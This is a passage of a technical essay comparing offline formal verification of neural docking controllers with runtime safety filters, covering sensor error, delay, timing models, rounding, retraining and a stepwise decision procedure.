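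Their model lets the thrust on each axis differ from the command by up to 5%, and adds an arbitrary disturbance d to the thrust. They then compare two flights from the same start with different disturbances, d and d′. If x and x′ are the states in the two flights, the claim is that

sum of ‖x − x′‖² ≤ g² · sum of ‖d − d′‖²

where both sums run over all time steps so far. The number g, called a *gain bound*, limits how strongly thrust disturbances can affect the deputy's position and velocity.

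The most detailed calculation has separate variables for every neuron and proves the claim with g = 1.15. In tests on other systems, it ran out of memory on networks with 80 or more layers. The new method's main conditions depend only on the widths of the last two layers, and it gives g = 1.23 at best. The simplest method replaces the whole network with one number, the most the network can amplify a change in its input, and gives g = 1.79 at best.

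This bound is useful evidence that small thrust errors don't grow out of control, and it covers flights of any length from any start. But it doesn't prove that the spacecraft obeys the speed rule, which sets a limit at each moment. For the steady 0.01-newton push, the bound allows a velocity change of 1.15 × 0.01 × √40, or about 0.073 m/s, within 40 seconds. That is ten times the benchmark's smallest starting margin and about twice the change the push would cause with the thrusters off.

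The model also has no thrust limit. With g = 1.15, a steady push of 1 newton can displace the deputy by at most 1.15 metres, so the controller must resist each metre of displacement with at least 0.87 newtons. For a deputy at rest 70 metres from the chief along each axis, this implies a command of about 61 newtons per axis, but the benchmark's thrusters supply 1 newton. In the model, the deputy would reach about 5 m/s along each axis within a second, although the speed limit at that distance is 0.4 m/s. A closed loop with a good gain bound can therefore still break the speed limit immediately.

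The same result implies that undisturbed flights from different starts converge towards each other. It doesn't establish that they converge on the chief, and Wang and colleagues give an example of a system that meets their conditions but never settles at a fixed point. Their framework can also represent thrust limits and delays, but the docking study includes only the 5% thrust error and the added disturbance.

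### A velocity error of 0.01 m/s

Suppose the deputy's sensors can be wrong by up to 0.01 m/s along each axis. At the benchmark's tightest corner, where x and y are both 70 metres, they measure −0.28 m/s on both axes. This reading lies inside the initial set and gives a speed of 0.3960 m/s, just below the limit of 0.4033 m/s.

The true velocity could be −0.29 m/s on both axes, which would make the deputy's speed √2 × 0.29, or 0.4101 m/s. The deputy would then exceed the limit by 0.007 m/s before the policy issued its first command. An error of 0.0052 m/s on each axis is enough to bring the speed to the limit.

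Position errors matter much less because the speed limit changes by only 0.002 m/s per metre. The sensors would have to overestimate the distance by about 3.6 metres to use up the same margin.

The engineer can fix the starting condition by letting the policy take over only when the measured velocity is within 0.27 m/s on each axis. The true velocity is then within 0.28 m/s. This rule rejects only about 7% of the velocity combinations that the benchmark allows.

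The harder problem for the offline proof is that the policy receives a wrong velocity every second. In the one-axis braking example, an error of 0.01 m/s changes the thrust by 0.012 newtons, and over time this adds at most 0.01 m/s to the deputy's velocity. A policy that changes thrust more in response to the same error could add more.

The error can make a grid policy select the wrong cell. The velocity cells that Kresse and colleagues use are about 0.006 m/s wide, so an error of up to 0.01 m/s in either direction can reach as many as five cells along each velocity axis. A verifier would then have to consider up to 25 commands for a single true state, instead of the one considered in the published proof, which assumes exact readings.

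The filter can allow for the velocity error by lowering its speed limit by √2 × 0.01, or 0.014 m/s. Close to the chief, this reduces the limit from 0.2 to 0.186 m/s, which will probably slow docking only slightly. At the tight corner, the filter would brake at once. If the true speed is already 0.4101 m/s, the filter can't prevent the violation, but braking at full thrust will end it in less than a tenth of a second.

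### Thrusters and delay

The benchmark assumes that each thruster produces exactly the commanded force. If the deputy's mass differs from the assumed value, for instance because it has burned fuel, the effect is similar to a thrust error, since acceleration is thrust divided by mass.

A proportional thrust error can't turn braking into acceleration, so the policy still has some protection at the tight corner if it brakes there. But such an error can push the deputy over the speed limit when the filter makes the smallest possible correction. In the earlier example of full sideways thrust, the filter changed the command to about (−0.85, 1) to stay just below the limit. If the first thruster produces 5% too much thrust and the second produces 5% too little, the deputy exceeds the limit by about 0.005 m/s at the end of the one-second step. The filter should test its correction against the worst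 combination of thrust errors, and a verifier needs to allow for the same errors at every step.

The benchmark also assumes that a new command takes effect the instant the policy reads the state. Suppose another controller hands over to the policy at the tight corner while pushing the deputy towards the chief at full thrust on both axes. The deputy gains 0.0012 m/s every hundredth of a second this thrust continues, so a delay of about 0.06 seconds uses up the margin.

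Computing the command should take only a small part of that time. On the radiation-tolerant processor that Dunlap and colleagues tested, the network and the explicit filter each took less than half a millisecond. The circuit that Kresse and colleagues built for their policies needs nine clock cycles at 100 MHz, or 90 nanoseconds. An engineer should therefore also measure how long the sensors take to deliver a reading and how long the thrusters take to respond.

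Both guarantees can account for a known delay. A verifier can represent the previous thrust with two extra variables and apply it for the first part of each second. A filter can predict the state at the time its command takes effect, or use a stricter condition, as Ogri and colleagues did.

### How timing models can change the verdict

Most verification tools in the competition hold each command constant between the policy's decisions, as the benchmarks specify, but immrax assumes *continuous feedback*, in which the policy updates its command at every instant.

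The competition's single-pendulum task shows that this difference can decide the result. The pendulum starts leaning 1.0 to 1.175 radians from upright, and the policy has half a second to bring the angle below 1 radian. The angle must then stay between 0 and 1 radian for another half second. The tools use the same network, starting angles and rule:

| How the tool models time | Result |
| --- | --- |
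| Continuous motion, command held for 0.05 seconds | proved by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
| Continuous motion, command updated continuously | falsified by immrax |
| Steps of 0.05 seconds, forward Euler | violation found by sampling |

In immrax's counterexample, the pendulum starts at its largest angle and highest velocity and doesn't get below 1 radian in time. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the disagreement to immrax's different model. JuliaReach needed a very fine error tolerance and 12 separate boxes to prove the claim, so the policy probably meets the deadline only narrowly when it holds its commands. If so, a small change in timing can reverse the result.

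They report a similar disagreement on a task about controlling a rotating body. The 2026 evidence on that task is unclear because the results table lists the claim as falsified by immrax, while the text describes it as verified.

A safety proof that assumes continuous feedback would not cover a docking spacecraft that holds each command between updates. With continuous feedback, the policy could reverse a bad first command at the tight corner almost immediately, so the proof would not account for the risk of holding that command.

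The pendulum violation in the last row comes from Akinwande and colleagues, who replaced the continuous motion with forward Euler steps. In their sampling, two claims about a cart with a swinging weight also appeared to fail with these steps, although several tools prove both in continuous time. They caution that continuous-time results don't automatically carry over to discrete time.

Euler steps cause two problems. The first is an error in the computed position that builds up each second. For a given sequence of thrusts that obeys the speed limit, this error stays below about half a metre over the benchmark's 40 seconds, ignoring the small orbital terms. An error of that size changes the speed limit by only about 0.001 m/s, though the policy would also react to the shifted positions.

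Second, a discrete-time proof covers only the moments at which the model computes a state. In the discrete version of the robot navigation task, a robot that cuts across the corner of an obstacle between two samples would count as safe, whereas a continuous-time tool would catch the collision. For docking, any speed violation between two legal samples is smaller than 0.0001 m/s, so adding a buffer of that size to the speed rule prevents such violations, but it does not fix the position error.

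### Leaving the plane and turning

The benchmark's deputy moves in two dimensions and can thrust along either axis of the orbital frame regardless of which way it is facing. A real deputy also moves out of the plane, and this motion counts towards its total speed. At the tight corner, an out-of-plane velocity of 0.077 m/s would bring the fastest start up to the speed limit.

The filter's formula extends directly to three dimensions, as in the docking tests by Dunlap and colleagues. An offline proof in three dimensions needs two more variables and a policy that controls them, so the planar result offers little beyond confidence in the method.

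Rotation affects both guarantees because thrusters fixed to the spacecraft turn with it. If the deputy's orientation estimate is off by 5 degrees, about 9% of its thrust acts perpendicular to the intended direction. One second of full thrust on one axis then produces 0.007 m/s of unintended velocity, about as much as the smallest starting margin.

In the simulation by Çınar and colleagues, the bound on the orientation error starts at 1 degree and grows by 0.01 degrees per second, reaching 5 degrees after 400 seconds. Narrowing the approach corridor to match this bound kept the spacecraft inside the true corridor. A docking filter could similarly lower its speed limit as the orientation becomes less certain.

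### Arithmetic in the verifier and on board

A computer rounds the result of almost every calculation. In single precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A neural network's output can therefore depend on the number format and the order of additions.

Even if a verifier accounts for rounding in its own calculations, its bounds apply to an ideal network with exact arithmetic. The spacecraft runs a rounded version, so the bounds may not hold in flight. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) demonstrate this problem in *No Soundness in the Real World* by building networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular number format or order of operations triggers. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

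An attacker designed these networks to deceive a verifier, so they are weak evidence about a small docking policy that the engineer's own team trained. Ordinary rounding would probably change that policy's thrust by far less than 0.001 newtons, and even a 0.001-newton change would alter the velocity by less than 0.0001 m/s in a second. The attack matters more if the network comes from an outside supplier. In either case, the engineer should verify the exact network file that will fly and test it on the flight processor, although testing alone can't rule out a hidden trigger.

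Fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a fixed number of digits after the point, makes rounding error easier to account for because the error has a known bound. Kresse and colleagues use a circuit that takes 12-bit inputs and needs no floating-point multiplication. Their verifier also allows for its own floating-point errors or checks that a calculation is exact. Rounding a sensor reading to 12 bits could still move a state near a cell boundary into the next cell, so the engineer should treat this rounding as another measurement error.

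A filter for the speed rule needs only a few arithmetic operations, so an engineer can bound its rounding error directly and subtract that bound from the speed limit. An optimisation filter also needs a margin for solver error, because its solver may stop when a constraint is only approximately satisfied.

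## Choosing between offline proof, a runtime filter, and both

A team can build margins for disturbances, sensor errors and rounding into either method, so the need for these margins rarely settles the choice. The methods differ more in what they guarantee and in how much work it takes to keep that guarantee when the policy or the mission changes.

| Question | Offline proof of the policy | Runtime filter |
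| --- | --- | --- |
| What does it guarantee? | the speed rule for every flight from the initial set | the speed rule from every state in the filter's safe set |
| For how long? | up to the proved horizon, at best until docking | as long as the filter runs |
| Does it cover arrival? | it can | no |
| What if the flight starts outside the initial set? | no guarantee | still safe if the start lies in the safe set |
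| What must the team redo after retraining? | the whole proof, which may fail | the docking tests, but not the safety proof |
| What does it add on board? | one check of the starting state | a program that runs at every step |
| Does it change the policy's commands? | no | yes, near the limit |
| What do extra state variables do? | make the proof much harder | make a formula for the safe set harder to find |
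| What does a larger network do? | makes the proof harder | leaves the safety proof unchanged |

### Where the guarantee stops

A proof gives no guarantee for a deputy that starts outside the initial set. For example, Kresse and colleagues certified their second grid policy without needing to repair it, yet 4.4% of 1,000 simulated flights were unsafe when the deputy started on a circle 130 metres from the chief.

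The spacecraft must therefore confirm it is inside the proved set before it hands control to the policy. This check only compares four numbers with their limits, which is far less work than a filter does, but it means that even a complete proof requires some safety software on board. The team also needs a plan for starts that fail the check, such as having a conventional controller slow the deputy down first. The filter has no such gap in coverage for the speed rule.

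The two approaches are more evenly matched on how long their guarantees last. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a verified drug-dosing system, describes closed-loop verifiers as fundamentally limited to finite horizons because their errors compound. That is fair for most tools in the competition but too strong in general, since Kresse and colleagues followed every flight until it reached the docking square.

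### Retraining

Retraining changes the weights, so the proof has to be repeated. That may take under an hour with a grid policy or most of a day with a chain of certificates, which is manageable. But nobody can predict the outcome, which makes planning hard for a team that retrains every week. The three grid policies came from the same training method, yet one needed no changes and another needed 3,309.

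The filter's safety proof survives retraining, but the evidence for arrival doesn't, and training with a filter can make that evidence misleading. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* compared 880 trained policies, testing each one with its filter on and off. These are the docking rates for one group, which trained with an implicit switching filter:

| Task | Penalty for interventions during training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off |
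| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planar | no | 92% | 34% |
| Planar | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three-dimensional | no | 50% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional | yes | 89% | 92% |

The planar policies had come to depend on the filter, and penalising its interventions reduced this dependence but did not remove it. Only some of the random seeds in each group produced dependent policies, so chance also played a part. The most reliable method in the study was to train without a filter and penalise violations of the safety rules directly.

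A team that wants both an offline proof and a runtime filter may find that a policy trained with the filter is unsafe without it. Any attempt to prove that the policy alone is safe would then fail.

### The STARS programme

In a three-year programme called Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS), the US Air Force Research Laboratory relied on a runtime filter for safety and also investigated direct verification.

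According to Hobbs and colleagues, the programme's filtering approach covers 14 constraints at once. Besides the speed rule, these include keeping clear of other spacecraft, pointing sensors away from the Sun, and holding temperature and battery charge within limits. An optimisation filter enforces most of them. A cap on total fuel use doesn't fit the barrier-function form, so a switching filter handles it.

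During the mission, human operators can change the value of a constraint in the runtime filter, switch it off or raise its priority. They can't steer the policy's goals in real time, because the technique wasn't mature enough, so they choose among policies trained in advance. An offline proof lacks the filter's flexibility. If an operator lowers the speed limit near the chief from 0.2 m/s to 0.1 m/s, a proof that the policy keeps to 0.2 m/s doesn't show that it meets the new limit. A new filter setting is sound only if the thrusters can enforce the new limit and the deputy already obeys it.

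The team tested the policy and filter together on drones programmed to move like satellites. The system kept performing its task and stayed within its constraints despite real disturbances. The task was inspection for a hypothetical mission, so the results are encouraging evidence about filters in general but only indirect evidence about docking.

STARS worked with researchers at Stanford to directly verify a planar docking network. Hobbs and colleagues report that the Stanford researchers proved that the deputy eventually docks from anywhere in a bounded region and that it never crashes. This description fits the certificates of Mandal and colleagues, but not their k-induction result or the 256-unit policy they started with.

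Hobbs and colleagues call the verification work state of the art, but say it also shows that current methods are limited to few observations, few actions and relatively simple dynamics. This judgement looks right for proofs of arrival, but it is somewhat too pessimistic for short safety proofs. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, which fails on the four-variable docking problem, verified two nonlinear systems, a quadrotor with 12 state variables in 33 seconds and a rotating body with six in 5 seconds.

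Whether an offline proof is feasible therefore depends on the task's duration and the range of starting states as well as the number of variables. The quadrotor task lasts only 5 seconds, and half of its variables start at exactly known values. The rotating-body task lasts 3 seconds, and each variable starts in a range 0.01 wide. A realistic docking in six degrees of freedom would combine many variables with a wide initial set and several minutes of flight, and no tool in the competition has verified a problem like that.

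### What can go wrong with each

A runtime filter protects the spacecraft even if the policy is poor or the team replaced it the day before launch, and engineers who rely on the filter have far less software to prove correct.

But the filter can command the thrusters, so its mistakes affect the spacecraft too. Suppose the deputy is close to the chief and approaching at 0.1 m/s, while a faulty sensor keeps reporting 0.5 m/s. A switching filter whose backup is full braking would reverse the deputy and, in under 4 seconds, drive it past 0.2 m/s in the opposite direction. An unfiltered policy would receive the same false reading and might do something equally bad, so this is a better reason to check the sensors than to remove the filter. However, the filter does add the risks of errors in its own code and conflicts between its constraints.

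A filter might also stop the deputy from arriving. The speed rule can't do this alone, but a set of 14 constraints might. For example, a rule that keeps a sensor pointed away from the Sun could stop the deputy from turning towards the docking port. Published docking tests offer little evidence either way. The only group in the table above that did worse with its filter on fell from 92% to 89%, and with ten trained policies that drop could easily be chance.

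An offline proof lets the policy command the thrusters directly, with no filter altering its output, so the commands in flight are the ones the team tested. The proof can also guarantee arrival, which may be the most important property for the mission.

However, the proof holds only for one network, one model and one region. When the real spacecraft departs from the model, the guarantee no longer applies, and nothing on board reveals this. For example, if a thruster loses half its force, a proof that assumed full force no longer holds, but the policy carries on as before. A filter that assumed full force also loses its guarantee, but it still measures the speed every second and keeps braking while the deputy is too fast, and operators can see from its log that something is wrong. For most missions, this seems to matter more than the risk of a bad intervention, at least when the filter is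 as simple as the one for the speed rule.

### Running the filter only where the proof fails

Before flight, a verifier can run the filter's test on every state in a region. If every state passes, the filter would have nothing to correct in that region, so the spacecraft can switch it off there.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a system for robot navigation. They trained more than 250 policies on each of two tasks and kept the five best for each. On the simpler task, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs on which each would collide.

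The method first divides the input space with a fast sampling procedure, then uses an exact verifier to check the regions that look safe. This leaves about 60,000 small regions that may be unsafe. Searching them all at every step would take time, so the program merges neighbouring regions. The merged regions include some safe states, so the filter runs more often than necessary, but it still runs in every state that may be unsafe.

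On the simpler task, running the filter at every step made an episode take 31 to 40 times as long to compute, even though the filter changed fewer than 9% of commands on average. When the filter was restricted to the unverified regions, it ran 29% to 45% of the time, and an episode took 13 to 22 times as long. Exact verification took about two hours per policy on a 160-processor cluster. Corsi and colleagues did not run it for the second task, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

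*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) uses the same division for a robot controller built on a large general-purpose model. It attributes the low number of overrides to the filter being off in most states. That can't be the whole explanation, because a filter that overrides only unsafe commands wouldn't intervene in the verified region even if it were on. The paper's "provably safe" region comes from the sampling procedure that Corsi and colleagues considered insufficient by itself. A docking team that copied this design should add the exact check before switching the filter off in any state.

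For the speed rule, the method would save almost no computation. One second of full thrust on both axes changes the deputy's speed by at most 0.12 m/s, so no command can break the rule within a second if the margin is larger than that. By a rough calculation, the margin is larger in about 94% of the benchmark's initial set. But the flight computer has to calculate the margin to know this, which is most of the filter's computation. On the radiation-tolerant processor that Dunlap and colleagues tested, an explicit filter is already too fast to be worth switching off.

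A proof about whole flights can also establish when the filter can stay off. JuliaReach's partial result would allow the spacecraft to leave the filter off for the first 40 seconds after a slow enough start. The deputy still obeys the rule at the end of that period, so the filter can then take over. But even the fastest legal approach from the starting square takes 339 seconds, so the filter would be off for at most an eighth of the flight.

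Selective filtering makes more sense when the filter requires a lot of computation, as an implicit filter can, or is so cautious that it changes commands that were already safe.

### Proving the filter and the policy together

No published proof appears to cover a docking filter and a neural policy as one system. A team could come close with existing tools by proving that the policy never triggers the filter. Suppose the filter intervenes when the predicted speed comes within 0.001 m/s of the limit. If a verifier proves that the policy always stays at least 0.001 m/s below the limit, the filter never intervenes on any flight the proof covers. The policy's proof, including any proof of arrival, then applies to the two together.

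If the policy needs the filter, the verifier has to model the filter's corrections as well. This adds cases to every step, but the filter also keeps the deputy within the speed limit, so after each second the verifier can discard every computed state that exceeds it. CORA's velocity bounds may grow to several metres per second on the docking problem. With the filter in the loop, they could never exceed about 0.5 m/s for a deputy approaching from the starting square. This would stop the computed sets from growing uncontrollably, though they might still be too loose to prove arrival.

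Another approach is to prove a simple controller safe first, then keep any network within the states that the proof covers. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a standard linear controller with capped thrust. A verifier checks a learned certificate for this controller, which defines a set of states that the controller never leaves. In flight, a switching filter uses that set as its safe set and the linear controller as its backup. However, the verifier works on a neural network's approximation of the motion, so engineers also have to account for the error in that approximation.

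*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) starts from a controller that permits a range of actions in each state. In one example, a train may accelerate or brake as long as it can still stop before a given point. Engineers use a proof assistant to show that every permitted action is safe over any number of control cycles, including the motion between decisions. They then extract a runtime monitor from the proved controller and use it as the filter. The proof needs a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and still holds after every cycle. For docking, the speed rule can itself serve as the invariant.

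The same kind of proof can also make the filter unnecessary. *Vancomycert* describes an earlier method, VerSAILLE, that turns the range of permitted actions into a requirement on the network. Any network that meets the requirement is covered by the guarantee for unlimited time. For docking, the network's thrust would have to keep the deputy within the rule for the next second from every state that obeys the rule. A verifier would have to check only one decision at a time, and the team would repeat only that check after retraining.

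The competition's policy would probably fail this requirement, which covers every state at the speed limit, including many that the policy rarely visits. Training also discouraged speeding only weakly. The failures would at least show the team where the filter has to stay on.

### A patch as a filter computed before flight

Kresse and colleagues compare their repaired policies to a "statically compiled shield". The spacecraft carries no backup controller and makes no safety calculations in flight. Since the final verification follows the patched policy all the way to docking, the overrides can't block arrival, which no ordinary filter can guarantee.

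A patched policy has the same limits as the proof, so the patch can't respond to a disturbance that the verifier didn't include. A team could also fly the patched policy with a speed filter, which would be the only protection outside the certified region and would rarely or never need to intervene inside it.

### A decision procedure

The order of these steps matters, because the early ones are cheap and can make the later ones unnecessary.

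1. Look for a formula for the safe set of each rule. If there is one and the thrusters can enforce it, plan to fly a filter. If there isn't, try a filter built around a proved backup controller. If that fails too, a guarantee has to come from the policy, and the team should design the policy for verification from the start.
2. Decide whether a failed approach is acceptable. If the deputy can retreat and try again, thorough testing of arrival may be enough. If it has to dock the first time, the team needs a proof of arrival, and a filter can't provide it.
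3. Find out when the policy will stop changing. Until then, spend the offline effort on the filter and on tests that run automatically after each retraining.
4. Once the policy is final, search for counterexamples and then give a verifier a fixed budget, such as a week of computing. Keep any partial result.
5. Remove the filter only if the proof covers the whole flight, every start that the handover allows and realistic errors, and if the filter is a greater risk than the situations it protects against.

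#### A small planar policy that will not change

Suppose a team uses a conventional controller to bring the deputy into the benchmark's starting square, then a fixed policy to dock it in the orbital plane. The speed rule has an explicit safe set, so the team plans a filter. Because the mission allows only one attempt, the team also wants proof that the deputy will arrive, so it trains a grid policy of the kind Kresse and colleagues certified. Verification and any repairs should take about an hour. If the team had to keep the competition's tanh network, it would probably rely on the filter and many test flights.

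In theory, a policy that has been proven safe doesn't need a runtime filter. The team should probably still fly the filter, because it runs in a fraction of a millisecond and protects against bad handovers and unexpected forces. It also serves as an alarm, because if the proof shows that the filter never needs to intervene, any intervention means that the flight has departed from the model.

That requires a margin for sensor error. If the reading of each velocity component can be off by 0.01 m/s, the filter lowers its speed limit by 0.014 m/s, and the measured speed can exceed the true speed by the same amount. The verifier therefore has to include the same sensor error and show that the true speed stays 0.028 m/s below the original limit. The fastest starts at the nearest corner are only 0.007 m/s below it. The simplest remedy is to accept a handover only if each velocity component is below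 about 0.265 m/s, instead of the benchmark's 0.28.

#### A six-degree-of-freedom policy that the team often retrains

Now suppose the policy controls rotation as well as position, and a new version arrives every few weeks. The state has at least 13 variables: three each for position, velocity and rotation rate, and four for orientation. The motion is also nonlinear, which Akinwande and colleagues say makes closed-loop verification harder. Proving the whole flight safe is not yet feasible, and the next version would make the proof obsolete anyway.

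The team therefore relies on a filter. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, built one for a similar spacecraft, with nine constraints on its motion, orientation, temperature and power. Constraints can conflict, so the filter may relax some of them at a cost:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² + w₁δ₁² + w₂δ₂² + …

subject to ḣᵢ + αᵢ(hᵢ) ≥ δᵢ for each constraint i

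A negative δᵢ relaxes constraint i, and the weight wᵢ sets the penalty for doing so. The paper recommends a weight of zero for constraints that the spacecraft must never violate. Taken literally, this would remove the penalty for relaxing them, so the team should instead fix δᵢ at zero for those constraints. It then has to prove that the thrusters and reaction wheels can always satisfy all the fixed constraints at the same time. This proof is the hardest offline work in the project, but the team does it once rather than for every policy.

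The team runs each new policy through the same simulated dockings twice, once with the filter on and once with it off. If the docking rate is much lower with the filter off, the policy has come to depend on the filter, and the team can retrain it with a higher penalty for interventions or with no filter. Because the deputy's arrival is still only tested, not proven, the mission should set a deadline for docking, after which the backup controller takes the deputy to a parking ellipse around the chief.
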